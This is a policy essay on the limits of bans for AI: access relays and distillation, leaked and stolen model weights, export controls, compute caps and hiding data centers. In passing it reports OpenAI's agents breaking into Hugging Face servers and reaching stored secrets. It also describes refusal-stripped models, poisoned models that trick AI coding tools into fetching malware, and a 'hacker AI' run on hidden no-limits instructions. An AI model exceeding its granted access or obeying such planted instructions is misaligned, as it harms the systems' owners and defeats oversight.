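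The September advisory relies mostly on developers. It recommends that they look for warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and share what they find with each other. Sharing would help against a lab that divides its requests among several companies. The advisory also suggests giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, which would make the copied data less useful. But a developer that suspected the wrong customer would be giving worse answers to a legitimate paying user. The altered answers might also reach ordinary programmers who use a relay.

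Some technology companies oppose broad restrictions on distillation. In July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They called distillation an essential technique and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction through narrow legal and commercial measures. Nvidia has an interest in keeping models easy to build because it sells chips to the companies that build them, but a broad ban on distillation would also restrict many American developers.

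Developers could reduce the relays' supply by giving away less free credit and limiting how much a flat subscription can be used. That would shrink the relays' discount, but honest subscribers would also get less. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing demand instead, with cheaper access for academics and joint projects in which a colleague in a permitted country runs the queries. Cheap legal services drew many people away from pirated films, and these measures could similarly draw some researchers away from the relays. Neither measure would help a programmer in Beijing whom Anthropic refuses to serve at any price.

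## AI model weights: leaks, theft and legal controls

A relay can resell access to a closed model only while the developer keeps answering its requests, but someone who has the model's weights can run it without the developer and copy the weights as easily as a pirated film. Yet there is no public record of anyone selling stolen weights from a leading closed model. The best-known leaked model spread for free, and anyone can now legally download models that are only months behind the best closed ones.

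### Copying a model and running it

A trillion weights stored at one byte each come to 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second copies them in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Tunguz puts Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion weights, so copying it would take a little over six hours.

Running the copy is harder, because the chips have to hold all the weights in memory at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips. In practice it takes two servers with eight chips each, since the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. At the $22,500 per chip that Hao Global paid Lenovo, 16 chips cost $360,000. A criminal group could afford that, but two servers are too few to offer the model to the public.

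The holder also needs software that splits the model across the chips. Free programs do this for published models, but a closed model may have an unpublished design, so a thief might have to steal the developer's code too.

Someone who steals a model's weights can't get updates from the developer, just as the Soviet owner of a smuggled VAX computer couldn't get them from the manufacturer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so someone who stole Fable 5 in June would have been two versions behind by December.

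These needs make it hard to earn money by selling access to a stolen model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that even a government such as Russia's couldn't match OpenAI's prices, because it has too few chips and would operate on too small a scale. He allows a possible exception for an unreleased model with unusually good performance for its cost. Otherwise, the weights are worth most to someone who wants to use the model privately.

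### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for a copy, and Meta decided on each application individually. The license forbade commercial use.

On Friday, March 3, someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that more torrents soon followed, and that someone asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page. At two bytes per weight, the largest version is about 130 gigabytes and takes about 17 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reports that by March 4 one user was running the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, roughly what an expensive gaming card had at the time.

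Meta began sending takedown requests on March 6. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a GitHub notice in which the company described a user's copy as copyright infringement or unauthorized use. That copy went offline, but the torrents stayed up because BitTorrent has no central server to shut down. The film studios had faced a similar problem with DeCSS.

The requests may still have had some effect on people with something to lose, such as companies that risked a lawsuit if they built a product on the leaked files. Anonymous users risked very little. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

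Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smaller versions of LLaMA on a laptop. Stanford researchers built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA that month, but Alpaca is poor evidence of what the leak added, because Meta had meant researchers to have the model.

On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They said Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread, and asked how many researchers had received it and what Meta had done to stop them from passing it on. They also complained that the model would write a message posing as someone's son in trouble and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

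The senators feared fraud, malware and harassment, but the examples they could cite were minor. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken Alpaca offline because it gave false and troubling answers. Three months was a short time to find serious harm, and spammers would not have disclosed which model they used.

Meta kept sharing its models after the leak. The company said at the time that it would continue its open research, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*. In July 2023, it released Llama 2 for anyone to download and for most businesses to use commercially, so few people still had a reason to want the leaked files.

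Mistral, a French AI company, responded calmly to a similar leak. In January 2024, its chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older model. As with LLaMA, the leak came from among the people the developer had given the files to, and whoever posted them asked for no money.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists more than a dozen important open-weight releases since LLaMA, many of them from Chinese companies. The further these free models lag behind a closed model, the more a thief would gain from stealing it.

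In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a broad index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

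Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a larger gap on tests with private questions. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in a public test, so private tests may better predict how models perform on new work. Researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimated the lag on hacking tasks.

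| Estimate | Basis | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Raschka | Best American open model, December 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Positive Technologies and ITMO | Hacking tasks | 5–13 months |

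A stolen copy of the best released model would therefore give its holder a lead of perhaps three months to a year over people who download a free one, minus the time spent stealing it and getting it running. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Stealing one of those would give a longer lead.

Many criminals care less about having the best model than about having one that won't refuse their requests. Developers of closed models can block these requests, but anyone with a model's weights can retrain or edit it to remove the refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 free models whose labels said they had been altered in this way. The security company ReliaQuest finds that criminals on the forums it watches mostly discuss leading closed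 models, smaller models and uncensored open-weight ones, and talk less than they used to about models sold specifically for crime.

Free downloads are also risky. In November 2026, a scan of Hugging Face found five "uncensored" models that carried malware or tricked AI coding tools into fetching it, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). People had downloaded them 2,428 times, though not every download would have led to an infection. Five is a tiny share of the site's 3.27 million collections of model files, but people who want a model for hacking are unlikely to tell the police if it infects their own computers.

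Some buyers want more than free models offer. A government might want to use the strongest available model for spying without the developer seeing its queries. A rival developer might want to study how a better model works, which it can't do through distillation. Both could pay a great deal for stolen weights, but they may also be able to steal them without a middleman.

### Why stolen weights are hard to sell

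No sale of model weights has been documented, but some may have happened. A government that bought weights would keep quiet about it, and a developer might not know that its weights had been copied. Still, there are good reasons to expect few sales.

The first buyer of a file can post it online, leaving others little reason to pay for it, so the seller does best by finding one rich buyer who will keep it secret. Finding such a buyer is much harder than selling cocaine or servers, where each buyer needs a new delivery.

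A seller also has difficulty proving that the file is genuine without handing it over. The seller could let the buyer question the model, but could secretly forward the questions to the developer's official service, as a relay does, and pass back the answers. Escrow doesn't fully solve this, because whoever holds the file during the sale can copy it.

IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which retells a Financial Times report, describes criminals selling stolen logins for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 percent. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer closes the account. A buyer can test a login in a minute and doesn't need any chips. Other groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there. They are short of computing power, since they can already get a model for free.

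Using a model through someone else's account doesn't give the user its weights, but people sometimes confuse unauthorized access with weight theft. After outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one person interviewed by Fortune (2026) speculated that if a random online group could reach the model, China must already have breached it.

### The "hacker AI" that was an ordinary model

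Some criminals pay for models that are available for free. In December 2026, researchers from Positive Technologies and ITMO described services on criminal forums that claimed to offer special AI for cyberattacks with all restrictions removed. Access cost $60 to $700, according to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts the price of ordinary AI subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month.

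Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026) describes one service whose leaked source code let researchers see how it worked. The service ran an open-weight model from Mistral, with hidden instructions to pretend to be an AI without limits. It based its answers on public articles about computer security. Its sellers also advertised automatic network scanning and the ability to write viruses that change their own code, but neither feature existed.

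More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 of them had paid. If each paid once at a price in the range the researchers found, the service took in $12,000 to $140,000. That could be a good return on a free model and a page of instructions, but it isn't evidence of a large market.

CNews describes the buyers as mostly beginners, who would have struggled to tell a real hacking tool from a summary of public articles. They also had no genuine "hacker AI" to compare the product with, whereas someone who doubts a relay's "Claude" can compare its answers with the official model's.

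The researchers examined the code of only one such service, and Positive Technologies sells security products. Other sellers may offer something better. Still, a seller who can get $60 or more for a renamed free model has little reason to risk stealing a closed one.

### How developers protect weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organization RAND, provides the standard way to describe weight security. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. The budget listed for each kind of attacker is a rough guide to what such an attacker could spend on one operation.

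| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people and programs access to them, and preparing for employees who might steal them. It argues that developers would need government help to reach the highest security level. The LLaMA files had almost none of these protections, because Meta sent complete copies to outside researchers and relied on their promises not to share them.

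Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that store the weights. A model's answers are short, so a data center can serve many customers while sending out little data. If a developer capped a connection at a hundredth of a gigabit per second, copying out a terabyte would take about nine days, instead of 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, which would give security staff more time to notice the theft. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn that a thief could shorten that time by compressing the file first.

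Little public information shows which RAND security level developers have reached. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted measures, including limits on outgoing data, that were meant to stop most attackers but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework that year recommended RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities. Both companies were describing their own plans and practices, which outsiders couldn't easily check.

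Developers must now also guard against their own AI agents. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Such secrets are usually passwords and access keys, not weights. RAND's levels describe attackers by their staff and money, but an agent already running inside a company needs much less of either.

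### Export controls on weights and access

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the list of controlled exports for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Running at 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month.

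Companies would have needed a license to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for firms from the United States and its close allies. BIS exempted published weights, as well as closed models trained with less computing than the largest open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as developers published bigger models. That made sense because there is little point in blocking the export of a model worse than one anyone can download.

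The rule was aimed at companies that obey the law; hackers would not have applied for a license. An American developer that serves foreign customers often puts a copy of its weights in a data center abroad, and a license application would have let officials ask who guarded that copy. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, so it was never tested.

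On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the U.S. government ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for foreign nationals. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reports that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as a kind of export. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but withdrew both models.

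The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review of the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). That is probably why a Moonshot employee gave July 1 as Fable's release date when he denied that his company had copied the model.

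The June order worked quickly because the weights were still on servers that Anthropic controlled. Meta could not cut off access to LLaMA in the same way once the torrent was out. But the order also cut off lawful customers for almost three weeks, and it could not have stopped anyone from using a stolen copy.

The US government has not stopped developers from publishing weights. It debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supports open models. A ban might have led to a court fight over whether weights are protected speech, a question the encryption cases left open. Even if the ban had survived in court, it would have bound only American developers. Amazon couldn't have published Ergo in December, but anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro,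 a higher-scoring model from a Chinese company.

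## Which features of a product decide whether a ban holds

Every ban in the earlier cases leaked, but some leaks mattered far more than others. A single upload gave foreigners permanent access to PGP, while Soviet computing stayed years behind despite thousands of smuggled machines. The table compares the products on eight features and ends with the outcome for each. Street and online drug sales share a column because the product is the same.

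| | Illegal drugs | Encryption software | Pirated files | Computers for the Soviet bloc | AI chips | Access to closed models | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another unit | Low | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | High | High | The developer's computing costs | Almost nothing |
| What must reach the buyer | A packet | A file | A file | Crates | Servers | Messages | A file of about a terabyte |
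| Lawful makers | Very few | Many, in several countries | One owner per work | Many Western firms | One main manufacturer | One developer per model | One developer per model |
| Parts or support needed | None | Little | None | Parts, repairs, updates | Repairs, though buyers manage without Nvidia | Every answer comes from the developer | Chips to run it |
| Can buyers check quality? | Partly, after buying | Yes, from the source code | Yes | Mostly, but not sabotage | Yes | Poorly | Only once they have the file |
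| Law in the buying country | Illegal | Usually legal | Usually illegal | The state was the buyer | Legal to resell in China | Illegal in China if unregistered | Often a breach of copyright or license |
| Lawful substitutes | Few | Weakened export editions | Subscriptions | Soviet copies | Chinese chips, rented computing | Chinese models | Open-weight models |
| Price compared with the legal price | Perhaps 4 times, for cocaine | Free | Free or cheap | At least double | 1.3 to 2.1 times | 0.1 to 0.3 times | Free, for LLaMA |
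| What happened | A huge trade, but probably less use | Free copies abroad, weak browsers for years | Some people paid instead | Industry stayed years behind | Perhaps a third of China's AI computing | New relays within hours | LLaMA public in about a week |

Seven cases are too few to show which feature caused which result, especially because some features tend to occur together. Files, for example, are weightless and easy to copy. A market also formed in nearly all of these cases, and a ban that worked completely would have left little to study. The table supports only a few rough patterns, and each has an exception.

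If a product is easy to copy, a leak is permanent. One leaked file can supply everyone, whereas a smuggled chip adds only one chip to the buyer's supply. Encryption software fits this pattern least well, because most people kept using browsers with weak encryption for years after PGP became free to download.

A ban is more effective when buyers still depend on the maker after they get the product. Soviet factories, for example, needed parts and updates for their smuggled machines. Resold access to AI models is the clear exception. The developer produces every answer and can close any account, but the relay that resells access can cheaply replace a closed account.

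Risk usually multiplies the price of a cheap product but adds a smaller percentage to the price of an expensive one, as the break-even formula predicts. Resold access is again the exception, because relays pay far less than the official price for the access they sell.

Lawful substitutes draw buyers away from black markets, as music subscriptions drew listeners away from piracy. AI chips fit this pattern poorly. Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips abroad in 2024 and 2025, yet smuggling seems to have tripled between those years. Some buyers may have wanted hardware that no foreign company could switch off.

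Bans also tend to work better when the buying country enforces them. Drugs are the biggest exception, since nearly every country bans them and the trade is still enormous. Whether buyers can check a product's quality isn't clearly related to whether a ban holds. People who buy access to AI models through relays, for example, often can't tell which model they are using, but they buy anyway.

### Limiting a quantity and preventing any copy

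Some bans aim to reduce how much of a product people have, and others aim to prevent them from getting even one copy. Suppose smugglers make n attempts and the authorities stop each one with probability b, independently of the others. On average, n(1 − b) attempts succeed, and the chance that none succeeds is bⁿ.

If people make 100 attempts to evade a ban and each has a 95 percent chance of being stopped, five succeed on average, and the chance that none does is about 0.6 percent. When each attempt carries a server, the ban cuts the supply by 95 percent, but when each carries the same file, the ban almost certainly fails, because a single file that gets through can be copied.

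Chip controls mostly aim to limit how many chips Chinese companies get, so even smuggling on the scale of Epoch AI's median estimate doesn't show that they failed. Judging the controls requires a comparison with what those companies would have bought without them, which nobody can observe.

Developers restrict access to AI models both to slow some users down and to keep certain answers from getting out at all. A lab needs a great many answers to distill a model, so slowing it down helps, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer. In both cases, the developer can refuse future requests but can't take back the answers it has already sent.

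Model weights are the clearest case of a product that a ban must contain completely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes stopping dangerous models from being trained at all. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that all of them are gone.

Even with model weights, a delay can help if the worry is that a rival company will catch up, because a stolen model loses most of its value once free models match it. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon stays just as dangerous when better models exist.

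Whether a ban holds also depends on whom it targets. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to track chips and secure weights mainly to keep both from terrorists and small pariah states. They expect threats of sabotage, not export controls, to restrain the major powers. A terrorist group would struggle to buy thousands of chips unnoticed, so chip controls suit that goal fairly well. But it could run a stolen model on two servers, which makes protecting the weights much more important.

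### Does prohibition always fail?

People sometimes argue that AI controls will fail because prohibition always fails. This argument depends on three premises: some people will evade any ban on something they want, any evasion means the ban has failed, and AI products resemble the products that people obtained despite bans.

Every ban discussed here has leaked, but the cases are a biased sample. China's suppression of opium shows that even a large ban can come close to succeeding.

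A ban meant to reduce use can succeed even if some people evade it. Alcohol consumption during American Prohibition seems to have stayed below its earlier level despite widespread bootlegging. But a ban meant to keep a file secret fails once the file leaks.

The comparison with AI holds for model weights that have already been published or stolen, because they can be copied just like a pirated film. It fails for chips, which nobody can copy or make in secret. Access to a model is in between, because the supply depends on the developer but the accounts are easy to replace.

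A ban can reduce how much of a product people obtain and still do more harm than good, as critics said of the Cold War controls on computers. This evidence therefore doesn't show that a ban is worth having.

### When raising costs is enough

More enforcement doesn't always raise the price of a banned product. Cocaine became cheaper in the United States while the number of people in prison for drug offenses rose more than tenfold. It is therefore too simple to argue, as supporters of controls often do, that a ban doesn't have to stop every sale because raising the price is enough.

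A higher price also doesn't deter everyone. Soviet buyers paid at least double for smuggled technology and kept buying. At the $22,500 per chip that Hao Global paid Lenovo, 29,000 H100s would cost about $650 million. If smuggling doubled the price, the extra $650 million could stop a startup but probably not a government that considered the chips vital.

Finally, reducing purchases reduces the harm only if the harm depends on the quantity bought. The case for limiting chip purchases is strongest for ordinary commercial use of AI, which takes large numbers of chips every day. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that leading supporters of the chip controls make this argument. They accept that China will develop some leading models, but want to deny it the computing power to use AI throughout its economy. Ball finds the reasoning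 sensible but notes that the controls offer little protection if one advanced model is itself a weapon.

### Could controls inside chips drive AI underground?

Ball also warns that one proposed control could push AI use into "a kind of underground market." The proposal would build a monitor into every advanced chip, including those sold in the United States, to check whether someone was using AI maliciously. Ball argues that this would be at best a security flaw required by law and at worst a way for the government to watch all AI computing.

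Past cases support the concern about security. Export-grade encryption still exposed Americans to attack fifteen years after the rules changed, and Ball cites Chinese hackers who got into American phone networks through systems built for police wiretaps.

The prediction about an underground market is harder to judge, since no government has required AI chips to have such monitors. People can already run fairly capable models on their own computers, so someone with a small project could legally avoid a monitored chip. Someone with a larger project might pay extra for chips made before the rule. About 20 million leading AI chips without monitors already exist, so the premium would probably be small at first and grow as those chips became outdated. ANOM's customers wouldn't have bought their phones if they had known the FBI was reading their messages, and some lawful companies would also dislike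 having the government inspect their work.

The warning applies less to simpler controls. A location check doesn't reveal what a chip computes, so an honest owner has less reason to avoid it. But it also doesn't stop an owner in a permitted country from misusing the chip, which the more intrusive monitors are meant to prevent.

### Proposals for a worldwide limit

Export controls restrict only some countries. Several proposals would instead limit everyone, usually by capping the number of operations in one training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight such proposals, four of which set a figure. The table adds how many H100s, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would reach each cap in 100 days.

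| Proposal | Cap on one training run | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Methods for finding hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10²⁴ operations | 290 | Satellites, aircraft, power records, informants |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | Satellites, aircraft, power records |
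| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | None |

The two proposals with the highest caps also limit how fast a group of connected chips may run, to the combined speed of roughly 10,000 H100s in *A Narrow Path* and 100,000 in *Keep the Future Human*.

All four depend on knowing where the chips are, which is easiest for new chips because so few companies can make them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that combines production limits, a global registry and hardware that stops when it reaches its cap. These measures would work well on chips that leave the factory after the agreement begins. An owner who hid older chips beforehand would escape most of them, and Koopmanschap's later comparison lists no method in the proposal for finding such chips.

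*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deals with existing chips more directly by having governments declare them and move any group larger than 16 H100s into monitored data centers, while inspectors look for undeclared chips. The plan assumes that most owners will be honest or easy to find. Barnett supports a plan of this kind but warns that smuggled chips may have no paper trail, and that governments may stockpile chips if they expect a ban and may refuse to let inspectors into military sites.

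Past smuggling would make a future agreement harder to enforce. If 660,000 H100-equivalents did reach China, that is more than 2,000 times the number needed to reach the strictest cap in 100 days. China could declare them, but other governments would have trouble checking that it had declared them all.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

A fixed cap also weakens as researchers learn to train equally good models with less computing. The number of chips needed for a training run is

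N = C / (r × u × t)

where C is the number of operations, r is the chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice and t is the time in seconds. For C = 10²⁶, an H100 speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴, 40 percent use and 100 days (8.64 million seconds), N is about 29,000.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress by combining results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. Within families of Meta's LLaMA models that share a training method but differ in size, the score rose by an average of 0.168 each time computing grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Leading models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra computing didn't explain. Matching a year of that progress with computing alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much.

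If the sixfold rate continues, a model that takes 29,000 H100s today will take about 4,800 in a year and about 800 in two years. The table compares these numbers with the number of H100-equivalents in each of the 12 cases of alleged or reported diversion that Epoch AI lists. It is based on $22,500 per chip and about one kilowatt each, including cooling.

| | H100s needed | Legal price of the chips | Power | Cases at least this large |
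|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 29,000 | $650 million | 29 megawatts | 2 |
| In one year | 4,800 | $110 million | 5 megawatts | 5 |
| In two years | 800 | $18 million | 0.8 megawatts | 9 |

Only the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases are large enough today, and it isn't clear how many chips from either case reached one buyer, or reached China at all. The 4,800-chip order arranged by the broker "Mike" would be just enough in a year, and the 1,776 chips that Hao Global probably got into China would be just enough in two years. A smuggler's markup would also matter much less by then, since doubling the price of 800 chips adds only $18 million.

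The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending on which LLaMA family they used, and Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate, based on 231 language models, that the computing needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, the run would still need about 4,000 H100s after two years.

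Progress may also be slower for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over ten years, but finds that the gain could be only about 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ operations. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a single H100 could do the work of today's 29,000 in just under six years. The difference between large and small runs is a strong reason to doubt that extrapolation, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts for the next year or two.

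The calculation also leaves out the chips that developers use for experiments and failed runs, and it assumes a fixed level of ability. A smuggler who can train today's leading model in two years will still be behind companies that have the same algorithms and far more chips. This gap is somewhat reassuring to a government worried about competition, but not to one worried that smugglers will reach a particular dangerous ability.

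### How much computing leading models really use

Today's leading models may already need fewer chips than most people thought. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the calculation above, each of those models needed fewer than 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, far below Lennart Heim's figure of 100,000 or more chips.

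The two figures may not conflict. A LessWrong user, backslashN, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" is compatible with the strongest models having used more, and considered a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Fable 5. That would take about 88,000 H100s for 100 days, close to Heim's number. Nesov's figure is an outsider's guess, but it fits the wording of the disclosure.

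According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute would miss some capable models, and that the company has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ since June. Training a model on 2,900 H100s for 100 days would reach the lower threshold. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the recommendation more credible.

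The amount of computing used to train a model is also becoming a worse guide to what the model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that the first stage of training used to take 90 to 99 percent of the computing, so the amount used in that stage predicted ability fairly well. Developers now also rely on distillation, artificial training data and later training in reasoning. A group could improve a published model with far less computing than its developer used. *An International Agreement* therefore sets a separate cap of 10²³ operations for later training, which 29 H100s could reach in 100 days.

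Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that better algorithms will soon make any fixed cap obsolete, and suggest that experts revise it whenever a model reaches a given ability with less computing. But each reduction brings more universities and small companies under the rules, and means inspectors must find smaller sites.

### Can a large data center be hidden?

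Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and turns nearly all of it into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10-megawatt site, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. A site that size typically has large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on a 2,000-square-meter building stands out in satellite images.

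Smaller data centers look ordinary from above. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container. One program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. The sample was small, but the result is consistent with how ordinary the smaller sites look. Intelligence agencies may do better.

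The power needed for the training run in the earlier table would fall below this line within a year, from 29 megawatts to 5. Newer chips would lower it further, since their computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An owner could also divide the work among several small sites. That is still less practical than training in one place, but AI companies are researching it.

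Inspectors would then have far more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Visiting every data center above 0.1 megawatts once a year would take 27 to 82 inspections a day. Power records could narrow the search, but Ansari notes that they can't be used to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari also notes that no published study measures how often searches based on them would produce false alarms.

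A government that wants to hide a site has more options than a company does. It can keep foreign aircraft away, put the chips on a military base or generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce at least that much. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to hide.

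If satellites miss a large data center, one of its builders, technicians or researchers may still reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centers use many specialized parts besides chips, so their suppliers' records could reveal a site too. These clues also become rarer as sites shrink, because a room with 800 chips needs few staff and little unusual equipment.

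Finding a site is useful only if someone can act on the discovery. The United States could probably spot a large data center in China, but it has no right to inspect the chips inside. Better detection would therefore do little to enforce the current export controls there. It would help more in countries that cooperate with American inspectors, or under an agreement that China had joined.
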